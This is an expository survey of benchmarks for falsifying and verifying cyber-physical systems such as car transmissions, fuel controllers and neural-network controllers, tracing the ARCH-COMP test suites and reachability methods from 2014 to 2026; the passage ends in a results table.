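# Benchmarks for verifying cyber-physical systems with neural network controllers

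## Controllers, requirements and falsification

A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a physical process and the software that controls it, connected in a feedback loop. Examples include cars with cruise control, aircraft autopilots, pacemakers and the steam condensers of power plants. A fault in one of these systems can injure people or destroy equipment, so engineers look for faults before the system goes into service. They do much of this work on simulated models, often in Simulink, a block-diagram environment from MathWorks. Engineers have long derived the control software by hand from equations of the physical process, but some now train a neural network to replace it. To study whether the established ways of finding faults still work, researchers compare tools on benchmarks. Each benchmark is a shared test system with its own requirements and rules for counting success.

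### The feedback loop

Adaptive cruise control has all the parts of such a loop. The driver sets a speed, and the car holds it unless the car in front comes too close, in which case it drops back. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses the MathWorks model of this system. The plant, or physical side, is the motion of the two cars, and the controller is the software that sends an acceleration command to the following car. The external input is the acceleration of the lead car, which the controller cannot influence. The outputs are the speed and position of the following car. At each time step, the controller computes a command from the current state and the external input, the cars move accordingly, and their new state goes back to the controller.

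Everything that passes around the loop is a signal, a value that varies over time. A test of the cruise control is therefore a history of the lead car's behavior, such as fifty seconds of braking and accelerating. There are infinitely many such histories, and the car behind has to keep its distance in all of them.

### Three ways to choose a command

A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller works from the error e(t), the gap between the desired and the measured value. Its command is a weighted sum of three terms:

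u(t) = K_p · e(t) + K_i · ∫e(t)dt + K_d · de(t)/dt

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The engineer tunes the three weights. In the steam condenser that Song and colleagues also studied, a PID controller uses the error in pressure to set the flow rate of cooling water.

Model predictive control (MPC) needs a mathematical model of the plant. At each step, the controller uses the model to predict the results of different command sequences over a short period, picks the sequence with the best predicted result and applies its first command. The MPC version of the cruise control predicts the motion of both cars with a linear model and optimises the following car's acceleration to keep a safe distance.

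In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), most of the work happens before the controller goes into use. A neural network issues commands to a simulated plant, a reward function scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the total score. The result is a policy, a function from the observed state to a command. For the cruise control, Song and colleagues wrote a reward that penalises any breach of the safety distance and increases as the car's speed approaches its target. After training, the controller computes each command in one pass through the network, without explicit prediction, and the network contains no explicit rule about the safety distance.

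Engineers can often replace a traditional controller, such as PID or MPC, with a neural one, such as a DRL policy, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, illustrate this with an electric motor, where a single learned block replaces the hand-derived control law. They examined 62 Simulink models, half with traditional controllers and half with controllers they class as AI-enabled (mostly DRL, with a few other neural networks and fuzzy-logic controllers). Blocks that enforce limits on signals were common in the traditional models but largely missing from the AI-enabled ones. Without these blocks, the only protection against an extreme command may be what the network learned in training.

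### Requirements as formulas

To search for faults automatically, a tool needs a requirement that a computer can evaluate. Most work in this field uses signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Its smallest formulas are conditions at one instant, such as speed ≤ 120. Two operators extend a condition over a stretch of time:

- always[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at every moment from a to b;
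- eventually[a,b] φ holds if φ is true at one moment or more from a to b.

The operators can be nested. In the yearly ARCH-COMP competition, research groups compare tools for verifying continuous systems and hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. One of its requirements, for a line of five cars, is always[0,70] eventually[0,30] (gap ≥ 15), where the gap is between the fourth and fifth cars. For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap must reach 15 within the following 30 seconds.

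A verdict of true or false gives a search little to work with, since a run that almost broke the requirement and a run that came nowhere near breaking it get the same answer. STL therefore also has a graded reading called robustness, a number for how far a run is from violating the requirement. A positive value means that the run satisfies the requirement and a negative value that it violates it. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which build the number up from the parts of the formula:

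- for a condition h ≥ 0 at time t, robustness is the value of h at t;
- for "not φ", it is the robustness of φ with the sign reversed;
- for "φ and ψ", it is the smaller of the two values;
- for "always φ", it is the lowest value that φ reaches in the time window;
- for "eventually φ", it is the highest.

The requirement always[0,20] (speed ≤ 120), for example, means that speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The condition is equivalent to 120 − speed ≥ 0, and "always" takes the lowest value of 120 − speed in the window, so the robustness is 120 minus the peak speed. A hypothetical run that peaks at 112 has robustness 120 − 112 = 8. One that peaks at 123 has robustness 120 − 123 = −3 and violates the requirement.

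Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues tested the same requirement on a Simulink model of a car with an automatic transmission. With full throttle at first and none later, the speed peaked at 119.6 within the 20-second window, for a robustness of about 0.4. The car passed 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer applied. With full throttle throughout, the speed reached 120.2 at the twentieth second, which violated the requirement with a robustness of about −0.2.

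The sign convention is common but not universal. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, restrict robustness to the range from 0 to 1 and assign 0 to every violation. The rule for "and" can also hide changes in one quantity when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a run is 8 km/h below its speed limit and 900 revolutions per minute below its engine limit. The smaller value is 8, and it stays 8 while the engine margin shrinks from 900 to 10, so a search that uses only the combined number cannot detect that the engine is close to its limit. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, call this the scale problem and describe one of the competing tools, ForeSee, which was built to get around it.

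### The search for a violation

Falsification treats the search for a fault as a minimisation problem. A tool called a falsifier looks for the input signal that gives the lowest robustness and checks whether that value is below zero. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) traces the idea to the introduction of quantitative semantics for an older logic related to STL. Song and colleagues describe the basic loop as follows.

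1. The falsifier proposes an input signal. The first few are usually random.
2. The simulator runs the model on that input and records the outputs.
3. A monitor computes the robustness of the run, and the falsifier keeps the input if the value is the lowest so far.
4. If the value is negative, the search stops and the falsifier returns the input as a counterexample.
5. If not, an optimisation algorithm uses the inputs and values collected so far to choose the next input, and the loop starts again. When the budget of simulations runs out, the search ends without a result.

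A computer cannot search over arbitrary curves, so the falsifier first describes each signal by a few control points and fills in the values between them. For the transmission model, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used seven control points for the throttle and three for the brake, so the falsifier searches for ten numbers that produce a dangerous drive.

Falsifiers differ most in the fifth step. Robustness contains nested minima and maxima and passes through a complicated simulation, so its graph has kinks and many separate valleys, and methods that follow a slope downhill are of little use. Tools instead use algorithms that need only the robustness values. Simulated annealing, for example, tries changes to the current input and sometimes accepts a worse one to escape a shallow valley. These algorithms treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs, so the same falsifier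 runs unchanged on a PID controller and on a neural network. Since each trial requires a full simulation, researchers usually measure efficiency by the number of simulations a tool needs.

How much the guidance matters depends on the requirement. Khandait and colleagues report results for unguided random sampling alongside those of the competing tools. On the transmission model, random inputs pushed the engine speed past its limit in all ten runs, after 7.6 simulations on average, but they never broke the speed limit of 120 in ten runs. Judging from the two drives described above, this may be because even full throttle from start to finish breaks that limit by only 0.2, so nearly every random input falls short.

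### What a failed search means

A counterexample shows that the model violates the requirement, and anyone can simulate the same input again to confirm it. Whether the physical machine would also violate the requirement depends on how good the model is. A search that finds no counterexample shows very little about whether the model meets the requirement, because falsification can miss faults. Peltomäki and Porres describe it as sound but not complete.

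Unlike falsification, reachability analysis tries to prove a system safe, by computing a set that contains every state the system can reach. Abate, Althoff and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *The ARCH-COMP Friendly Verification Competition for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*. The tool starts from the set of all permitted initial states, computes a set that covers every state the system could be in over the next short interval, and repeats this from the new set. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, no permitted input can lead to one. For all but the simplest dynamics, the exact set cannot be computed, so each computed set is somewhat too large, and the excess can accumulate from step to step. If a set overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches, so the tool has to answer "unknown". Reachability tools also need the system's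 equations, whereas a falsifier needs only a model that runs. Neural controllers pose additional difficulties for these computations and have had a separate competition category since 2019.

The asymmetry affects any comparison between controllers. Suppose a falsifier finds violations in a traditional controller and none in the neural one that replaced it. The neural controller may be safer, or it may have faults that the search is bad at finding. Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond the falsifier's result.

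### What a benchmark has to fix

Two falsifiers can be compared only if they are run on the same task, and small differences in the set-up can change how hard that task is. A benchmark therefore has to specify at least five parts of the set-up.

- The model, which means the plant with its controller and also the simulation time.
- The requirement, down to its constants. For one limit on the error in an engine's air-to-fuel ratio, Khandait and colleagues list 0.007, while Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025), in *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, list 0.008 under the same label. The looser limit is harder to break.
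- The ranges and shape of the inputs. Two of the competition's fuel-control requirements have an identical formula and differ only in the permitted throttle angles, which put the engine in a different mode. As for shape, the competition has one variant in which each team chooses how to build its signals and another that prescribes the form, for instance a throttle that may jump at most once every five seconds. More frequent jumps allow more violent inputs but give the search more numbers to set.
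- The simulation budget. The competition allows 1,500 simulations per attempt. Yusuf and Gaaloul allowed 300 in their 2025 experiments, so a tool that typically needs 500 would look good in one setting and useless in the other.
- The number of repetitions. Most falsifiers make random choices, and a single run may be lucky. The competition asks for ten runs of each requirement and reports the falsification rate, the number of runs in which the tool found a violation.

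Khandait and colleagues also give the mean and median number of simulations, but only over the successful runs. A tool that succeeds quickly in one run out of ten and fails in the rest can therefore have a lower average than a tool that succeeds in every run, so the average means little without the success rate.

### Verification bias

All of this machinery works in principle for any controller. In practice, researchers developed and tried it mainly on traditional ones. Verification bias here means that concentration of verification methods and test systems on traditional controllers. (In medical statistics the same words refer to an unrelated error in judging diagnostic tests.)

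The bias towards traditional controllers affects both methods and test systems. Song and colleagues wrote in 2022 that existing falsification techniques were mostly designed for traditional controllers. They also noted that very few benchmarks with neural controllers were public, because companies keep their models private as intellectual property. Abate and colleagues write that industrial benchmarks in general are hard to come by and sometimes biased towards certain classes of problems. The bias is still present in the 2026 falsification competition, where two of the eight families of models have a neural controller, one to move a levitating magnet and the other to regulate a steam condenser.

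Verification bias in this sense describes where research effort went, and it does not imply that existing tools perform worse on neural controllers. Yusuf and Gaaloul hold that they often do, but a black-box falsifier makes no assumption about what computes the command. Testing the claim therefore requires experiments that change only the controller and keep the plant, the requirement and the budget the same.

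## The shared test systems of falsification research, 2014 to 2026

The bias towards traditional controllers goes back to the first models that falsification researchers agreed to share. Jin, Deshmukh and colleagues wrote in *Powertrain Control Verification Benchmark* (2014) that the field had few standard systems with requirements for comparing tools. The workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH) first met that year. Researchers have since proposed test systems there, and it also hosts the ARCH-COMP competition. Two car models from those early years, an automatic transmission and a fuel controller, account for more than half of the hand-written requirements in the 2026 falsification competition.

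### The automatic transmission

The transmission model comes from a MathWorks demonstration for Simulink. In *Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems*, Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos (2015) proposed it as a standard because several research groups already used it. They trace its use in testing to a 2003 article on generating inputs with a genetic algorithm. Other groups later searched it for violations or used it to work out requirements from a model's behavior. The model also runs quickly, which suits methods that need many simulations.

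The controller selects one of four gears, and the external inputs are the throttle and the brake. The model is small, with 69 blocks and only two continuous states, engine speed and car speed. Its switching makes it hard to analyse. Two state machines run in parallel, one for the current gear and one for the shifting, and the conditions for a shift depend on the state of the car, the driver's inputs and the time elapsed.

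Hoxha and colleagues wrote eight requirements for the transmission, each in English and as a formula. According to one of them, a car that has just shifted into first gear must stay in first for 2.5 seconds. The competition uses this version:

always[0,30] ((not g1 and next g1) → next always[0,2.5] g1)

g1 means that the car is in first gear, the arrow means "if … then", and "next φ" is short for eventually[0.001,0.1] φ, or "φ a moment later". A gearbox that shifts into first and straight out again violates the requirement. Hoxha and colleagues expected such gear requirements to be harder to falsify than limits on speed, because changes in the continuous state affect the sequence of gears only after a delay.

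They recommended several values for the numerical limits, such as 4,500 to 5,500 revolutions per minute for the engine and 120 to 200 miles per hour for the car. A low limit can be violated, so a falsifier has violations to find, but a high limit may be impossible to break, in which case the task is to prove that the car never reaches it.

The same proposal contained a second MathWorks demonstration, a fuel controller whose sensors fail at random. The later competition suite uses a fuel controller from Toyota instead.

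### Toyota's fuel controller

Jin and colleagues worked at Toyota's technical center in the United States. They explained that industrial models are often proprietary or too complex for academic tools, so they assembled a new model from published parts. The throttle and intake manifold, for example, come from another Simulink demonstration.

The controller sets how much fuel enters the engine. Its target is an air-to-fuel ratio of 14.7, at which the catalytic converter cleans the exhaust best. In normal driving, a feedforward part estimates the air flowing into the cylinder and computes the matching amount of fuel, and a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) corrects the remaining error. When the driver opens the throttle wide, the controller switches off the PI correction and aims for a richer ratio of 12.5. It has two other modes, for start-up and for a failed sensor.

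Jin and colleagues published three versions. The most detailed contains lookup tables and variable delays, and they thought falsification was the most that existing tools could do with it. They simplified the equations in the other two so that tools for proving safety might work on them.

The requirements concern the relative error μ = (λ − λ_ref) / λ_ref, where λ is the measured ratio and λ_ref the target. One of the competition's requirements is

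always[11,50] |μ| < 0.007

From the eleventh second, when the start-up phase is over, until the fiftieth, the ratio must stay within 0.7% of its target, or between about 14.6 and 14.8. The original requirement had the same form but a limit of 5%, and a falsifier called S-TaLiRo found no violation of it in 1,000 simulations. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019 Category Report*, state that the competition's limits make falsification possible but reasonably hard. A violation of the tighter limit is therefore evidence about the falsifier and does not mean the controller is unfit for a car.

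### From separate models to one suite

ARCH-COMP has published falsification results since 2017, and the Toyota model was in the first two editions. The competition still had no established collection of test systems, unlike comparable competitions for other kinds of verification tools. For the 2019 edition, the participating teams gathered models from the literature and earlier years in one shared repository. Ernst and colleagues count six models but name seven: the two car models, an F-16 fighter, a line of five cars, a wind turbine, a levitating magnet and a steam condenser.

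The F-16 model derives from one that Peter Heidlauf and colleagues presented at the ARCH workshop in 2018. It simulates a system that pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. An inner controller flies the aircraft, and an outer one, a state machine, steps through the recovery manoeuvre. The requirement is that the aircraft stays above the ground for 15 seconds:

always[0,15] altitude > 0

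In this task, the falsifier chooses only the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles, and no input varies over time. Converted to degrees, the permitted range is 36 to 51 for roll and −72 to −63 for pitch, so every simulation begins with the aircraft banked and in a steep dive. The 2019 report gave wrong ranges for pitch and yaw, so anyone who rebuilt the task from it would have been solving a different problem. *ARCH-COMP 2020 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2020) corrected the ranges and added that the teams had used the right ones.

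The model of a line of cars comes from a 2000 paper on the theory of hybrid systems with random behavior. The falsifier controls the first car, and an algorithm from that paper controls the four behind it. The benchmark's requirements are artificial because the organisers wanted to see how the complexity of a formula affects the search. The simplest, always[0,100] (y5 − y4 ≤ 40), limits the difference between the positions of the fourth and fifth cars to at most 40.

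The wind turbine was the slowest of the seven to test because its requirements cover 630 seconds of simulated time. By 2023 the organisers had dropped it, and that year they added a pacemaker, which stimulates the heart when it detects no natural beat for a given time. Menghi, Arcaini and colleagues (2023) write in *ARCH-COMP 2023 Category Report* that the organisers added the pacemaker because none of the other models came from medicine.

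### The levitating magnet and the steam condenser

Two of the seven models from 2019 have neural controllers. In the first, a magnet floats above an electromagnet, and the controller has to hold it at a reference position that changes during the run. The model comes from a MathWorks example of a design called NARMA-L2. In this design, a neural network learns from recorded behavior to predict the next position of the plant in the form

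next position = f(history) + g(history) · u

where u is the command and the history consists of recent positions and commands. To reach a reference position r, the controller solves this equation for the command, which gives u = (r − f) / g. The training is ordinary prediction from data, with no reward and no trial and error, so this is not a DRL controller.

The first requirement for the magnet allows a tolerance of tol = 0.005 + 0.03 · |Ref| around the reference position Ref:

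always[1,37] (|Pos − Ref| > tol → eventually[0,2] always[0,1] (|Pos − Ref| < tol))

Whenever the magnet is outside the tolerance, it must come back within two seconds and then stay inside for one second. At a reference of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. The competition also reports results for a variant that multiplies the reference by 0.04 instead of 0.03, which widens the tolerance to 0.085 and makes a violation harder to find. Hoxha and colleagues had already used the same pattern of formula for a traditional controller, their fuel controller with failing sensors.

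By 2023 the organisers had added a second requirement, which keeps the reference close to 2 and specifies how the magnet's position must change over time. The magnet must rise above 3.2 within the first second, settle roughly between 1.75 and 2.25 soon afterwards, and stay between 1.825 and 2.175 from t = 2 to t = 3 seconds. An engineer would be unlikely to demand such a large overshoot, so the formula probably describes how the magnet normally behaves. It serves to give falsifiers a requirement with several parts.

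In the steam condenser, the controller is a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one time step to the next, so that each command depends on what happened before. The falsifier varies the flow of steam by at most a quarter of one percent around its normal value. The pressure must be within a narrow band during the last five seconds of the run:

always[30,35] (87 ≤ pressure ≤ 87.5)

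No competing tool reported a violation of this requirement in 2026.

Both models came to the suite from people who build falsifiers. The developers of Breach, one of the tools in the 2019 competition, had already distributed the magnet model with their software as a demonstration. The condenser model comes from a 2019 paper by two members of the S-TaLiRo team on testing control systems with machine-learning components.

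### The count in 2026

The 2026 suite still has seven hand-built models. The table shows the number of requirements that Khandait and colleagues list for each, and leaves out five automatically generated models, which have one requirement each.

| Test system | Controller | Origin | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic transmission | Gear-shift logic | MathWorks demonstration | 10 |
| Fuel control | PI and feedforward | Toyota, partly from a MathWorks demonstration | 3 |
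| Line of five cars | Car-following algorithm | Research paper, 2000 | 6 |
| F-16 | Flight controller and state machine | ARCH workshop, 2018 | 1 |
| Pacemaker | Timed pacing rule | ARCH workshop, 2022 | 1 |
| Levitating magnet | Neural network | MathWorks example | 2 |
| Steam condenser | Recurrent neural network | Research paper, 2019 | 1 |

Neural controllers account for two of the seven models and three of the 24 requirements, or four of 25 if the magnet variant with the wider tolerance is counted separately. Their share of the requirements has hardly changed since 2019, when it was two of 24. Since then the organisers have removed the four requirements for the wind turbine and added one for the pacemaker and three with several parts, for the transmission, the cars and the magnet.

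In explaining how they chose systems for their own benchmark, Song and colleagues wrote that the falsification competition included only traditional systems. That is wrong for 2019 and 2020, when Ernst and colleagues listed the magnet and the condenser and named the neural network in each system's title. The *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (2021) mentions new requirements and participants but no change of direction, and Menghi and colleagues list both systems again in 2023.

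A weaker form of Song and colleagues' complaint holds, because the suite had few neural controllers and a tool could do well on most of it without handling one. They may have meant that the suite had no DRL controllers, the kind they wanted to study. But in the same passage they counted simple feedforward networks from another ARCH-COMP category as AI-enabled, and by that standard the magnet and the condenser also qualify.

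### Requirements from Volvo

In *Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues tried to make the tests more like industrial practice by changing the requirements but not the controllers. They pointed out that earlier benchmarks often combined a complex system with a short formula. Engineers at Volvo Cars, where two of the group worked, draw their requirements as Simulink diagrams, which can grow very large. The group published seven such diagrams, which a program translated into 17 STL formulas.

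The longest formula has 1,562 operators. Checking it against a single run takes 2.6 seconds on average, ten times as long as simulating the run. A count of simulations does not include this checking time, even though a tool with a slow monitor would spend most of its time checking runs after simulating them.

Each diagram contains one safety requirement and at least one activation requirement, which shows whether a run has meaningfully tested the safety requirement. In the introductory example, the safety requirement is a speed below 120 and the activation requirement is a speed above 100. A run that peaks at 80 meets the safety requirement but is not a useful test. A run that peaks at 110 belongs in a test suite, and one that peaks at 130 reveals a fault. Robustness alone also separates the first two runs, with values of 40 and 10, but it does not show at what point a run becomes a useful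 test.

Volvo's real requirements are confidential, so Lidén Eddeland and colleagues rewrote them for the automatic transmission. The resulting formulas keep the structure of the originals but are not meaningful as requirements for a gearbox. The group then used simulation to adjust the constants until between 2.5% and 34.2% of 1,100 sampled inputs violated each formula. For many of the formulas, they also supplied harder constants, with which almost no sampled inputs, or none, caused a violation.

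The collection is useful for testing how tools handle large formulas, but it gives no information about neural controllers, since all 17 formulas apply to the same gear-shift logic that researchers had been testing for years. None of the formulas is among the 2026 competition's requirements.

### Why the suite has so few neural controllers

Industrial models of any kind are scarce because companies keep them confidential, which is also why the Toyota and Volvo groups published substitutes. Confidentiality is the cause researchers mention most often, but it does not explain why neural controllers are rare among public models, since companies protect their traditional controllers too.

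Researchers who cannot obtain an industrial model need a substitute that is free to share, well documented and able to run on other people's computers. A software vendor's examples meet all three conditions, and three of the seven models in the 2026 suite come wholly or partly from MathWorks. Song and colleagues later searched MathWorks toolboxes and the ARCH literature, and nearly all the systems they found there had traditional controllers. Vendor examples can have other kinds of controller, as the magnet does, but the mix in a suite that draws on them depends on which controllers the vendor has chosen to demonstrate.

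Researchers have good reasons to keep a model once it is in the suite. Hoxha and colleagues chose the transmission because others had used it, and each new result on it gave the next group another reason to choose it. The competition also encourages reuse. Menghi and colleagues describe the suite as a baseline for research and encourage authors to compare their results with those of the competition. Khandait and colleagues repeat this advice in 2026, when the organisers also reprinted the 2025 results of one tool, Ψ-TaLiRo. They could do so only because the test systems had not changed.

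Replacing a model also creates work for every team. The developers of zlscheck, which joined the competition in 2020, rewrote all the models by hand in another programming language. The ATheNA team studies the internals of each model and writes a separate search aid for each requirement. Such teams need more preparation for a new neural test system and can't reuse their earlier results on it.

Even a stable suite is not perfectly comparable from year to year. Under the fourth requirement for the line of cars, a gap once had to last 20 seconds. In 2026 it has to last only 5, though the requirement's label is unchanged. The organisers may have shortened the duration because the older formula could refer to events up to 115 seconds into a 100-second simulation.

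The organisers changed the suite to fill other gaps. Ernst and colleagues concluded in 2019 that many tasks were too easy and that future ones should be harder. The pacemaker widened the range of applications, and the Volvo formulas addressed the size of requirements. Each of these aims could have led to more neural controllers but did not require them.

These explanations rest mainly on benchmark builders' accounts of their own choices and on the history of the suite. They do not show how common neural controllers are in industry, so it is impossible to judge whether two models in seven is too few to represent current practice. Two is a small number for comparing tools either way, since a falsifier's record on neural controllers in this suite depends on one magnet model and one condenser model. The separate ARCH-COMP category for neural controllers may also have drawn new neural models away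 from the falsification suite.

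## A separate competition for neural controllers, from 2019

Since 2019, ARCH-COMP has had a separate category for neural controllers, called Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS). Tools in this category use reachability analysis to try to prove that a controller meets its requirement. Five tools took part in the seventh edition in 2025, and four of them returned in 2026. Both editions reused the 12 benchmarks from 2024, none of which belongs to the falsification suite.

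### The class of problem

Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe the plants in the category by differential equations of the form

ẋ(t) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the list of state variables, such as positions and speeds, ẋ is their rate of change, and f is a known function. The command u comes from a feedforward network, which computes its output from the current input alone. The network reads the state at fixed intervals, such as every 0.1 seconds, and the command stays constant until the next reading. The category has covered feedforward networks since its first edition, according to the abstract of that edition's *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*.

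Each benchmark also has a set of initial states and a requirement with a time limit. The system may have to avoid an unsafe region, stay inside a safe one or reach a goal.

One of the 12 is adaptive cruise control, which Song and colleagues also used for falsification, but the task is different. In the AINNCS version, the lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110, and the following car starts between 10 and 11. The lead car then brakes with a fixed command of −2, and for five seconds the gap must be at least 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's speed. The tool has to cover every permitted starting state, but only one braking manoeuvre. In the falsification version, the tool varies how the lead car accelerates and brakes throughout the run. In most AINNCS benchmarks, as in this one, only the initial state is uncertain.

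### How the computation proceeds

Reachability analysis needs an extra step when the controller is a neural network, because the tool has to bound the network's commands before it can compute which states the plant can reach.

1. The tool starts from the set of all permitted initial states, usually a box with a range for each variable.
2. It bounds the commands that the network could give for any state in the set. CROWN, a method that two of the 2026 tools use, encloses the curve of each neuron between two straight lines and combines these lines layer by layer. The result is a pair of linear functions of the state, with the true command always between them.
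3. It propagates the plant over one sampling period with the command held constant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) handles this by adding the command to the state as an extra variable whose rate of change is zero. Many tools describe the moving set with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that covers their error.
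4. The set at the end of the period becomes the new starting set, and the tool goes back to the second step until the time limit.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, briefly explain why the result is a proof. The first set contains every possible initial state. If a set contains every state the system can be in at one step, the next set contains every state it can be in at the following step, because the tool may add states to the true result but never removes any. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

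The added states are also the method's main weakness. As an invented example, suppose the plant is ẋ = u, the sampling period is one second, and the network computes u = −0.5x. Each second, the state changes from x to x + u = 0.5x. Suppose also that x starts anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 and must never fall below −0.5.

A tool that handles state and command as separate intervals finds that the command lies between −0.6 and −0.4. Adding the two intervals gives a lowest new state of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and a highest of 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. But a state of 0.8 always comes with a command of −0.4, never −0.6, so the true range is 0.4 to 0.6. The tool's range is too wide because it ignores the connection between state and command, and it repeats this error at every step.

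| Time | True range | True width | Computed range | Computed width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 1 s | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 s | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 3 s | 0.1 to 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.55 to 0.8 | 1.35 |

The true range halves each second, while the computed range grows by 50%. After three seconds the computed range is 27 times as wide as the true range and extends below −0.5, so the tool must return "unknown" even though the system is safe.

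### Keeping the sets small

One remedy is to keep the connection between state and command. CROWN does this by returning linear functions of the state, not just a lowest and a highest command. If the network in the example were slightly curved and the linear functions were off by at most 0.02, the new state would be 0.5x ± 0.02. The computed widths would then be 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, and would keep shrinking towards 0.08.

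Another remedy is to split the initial set and analyse each piece separately. If the starting range is split into 0.8 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.2, even the crude interval method gives lowest values of −0.225 and −0.2 after three seconds. Both are above −0.5, so the requirement holds for those three seconds.

Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many variables, because the number of pieces multiplies. Halving each of 12 ranges gives 4,096 boxes. One of the competition's benchmarks is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, that must climb to a given altitude and stay there. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, report that the tool CROWN-Reach divided the initial set into 1,024 boxes and needed 58 minutes. Another tool, CORA, proved the same requirement in 33 seconds. It represents sets as polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved and preserve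 dependencies between variables.

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) distinguish tools that pass sets forward in this way from combinatorial tools, which encode the plant and the network as one large optimisation problem. This encoding lets combinatorial tools analyse both together, but it does not scale to large networks. Their tool, CLIPPER, instead propagates linear bounds through many time steps at once and splits the problem further only where the bounds are too loose.

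### Which test systems fit

The procedure restricts which systems can be used as tests. The plant must have known equations and should have few state variables, or splitting takes too much computation. The network should be fairly small, because each neuron with a curved activation function adds some error and computing time. The number of control steps also matters, because errors from one step carry over into the next.

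Many Simulink models do not meet these conditions. A lookup table, for example, interpolates between values stored at grid points, so its slope can jump at every grid point. If a set covers several grid cells, the tool can either bound them all together, which is imprecise, or split the set along the cell edges and follow more pieces. Jin and colleagues simplified two versions of Toyota's fuel controller for much the same reason.

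Switching logic causes a similar problem. When a set of car states straddles the threshold for a gear change, the car shifts in some of those states but not in others. The tool has to follow both groups, and each can straddle the next threshold. Shifts in the transmission model also depend on elapsed time, which adds clocks to the state.

Replacing a switch with a steep smooth curve does not fully solve this. Xie and Alanwar point out that a Taylor polynomial approximates a function around one point and converges only up to a certain distance from it. For the sigmoid, a common S-shaped curve, this distance at the threshold is πτ, where a smaller τ means a sharper switch. With τ = 0.01, no single Taylor polynomial can tightly bound the curve on a set that extends more than about 0.03 to either side of the threshold, however many terms it has. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials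 fitted to the whole set, and report that this changed some requirements from unknown to proven.

Both neural systems in the falsification suite fall outside the class of problems in AINNCS. The steam condenser's controller is a recurrent network, so a tool would have to track the possible values of the network's internal state along with those of the plant. A hundred internal values would add a hundred dimensions. The levitating magnet does not fit the standard form because its controller uses past positions and commands and divides by the output of a network.

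### The 12 benchmarks

The table gives the size of each system as Sasaki and colleagues describe it. A 3 × 64 network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The number of control steps is the time limit divided by the sampling period.

| Benchmark | State variables | Network | Control steps | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 50 | Keep a safe distance |
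| TORA (cart on a spring, with a rotating weight) | 4 | Three networks, two of them 3 × 20 | 20 or 10 | Stay in a box, or reach a goal |
| Unicycle (simple car) | 4 | 1 × 500 | 50 | Reach a goal |
| VerticalCAS (aircraft collision avoidance) | 3, plus the last advisory | Nine networks, 5 × 20 each | 10 | Stay over 100 feet above or below the other aircraft |
| Single pendulum | 2 | At most 1,000 neurons | 20 | Keep the angle in a range |
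| Double pendulum | 4 | Two networks, at most 1,000 neurons | 20 | Keep angles and speeds in a range |
| Airplane | 12 | At most 1,000 neurons | 20 | Limit sideways drift and rotation |
| Attitude control (rotating body) | 6 | 3 × 64 | 30 | Avoid an unsafe region |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 50 | Reach an altitude and stay there |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 | Obey a speed limit that depends on distance |
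| Navigation (robot) | 4 | Two networks, 2 × 64 each | 30 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal |
| CartPole (pole balanced on a cart) | 4 | At most 1,000 neurons | 500 | Balance the pole at the centre |

Several of the networks learned by imitating other controllers. The unicycle's network imitated a model predictive controller, and the attitude control network imitated a known nonlinear controller. Sasaki and colleagues mention reinforcement learning only for the docking and navigation controllers. A good result in this category is therefore not necessarily evidence about controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

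### Results in 2025 and 2026

Some benchmarks have several variants with different controllers or initial conditions, for 23 instances in all. For each instance, a tool can verify the requirement (prove that it holds), falsify it with a counterexample, or fail to decide. The four returning tools reached the same verdicts in 2026 as in 2025, so the table gives each of them one row. The fifth tool, NNV, took part only in 2025.

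| Tool | Verified | Falsified | Unknown or not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 (one on a smaller initial set) | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 8 |
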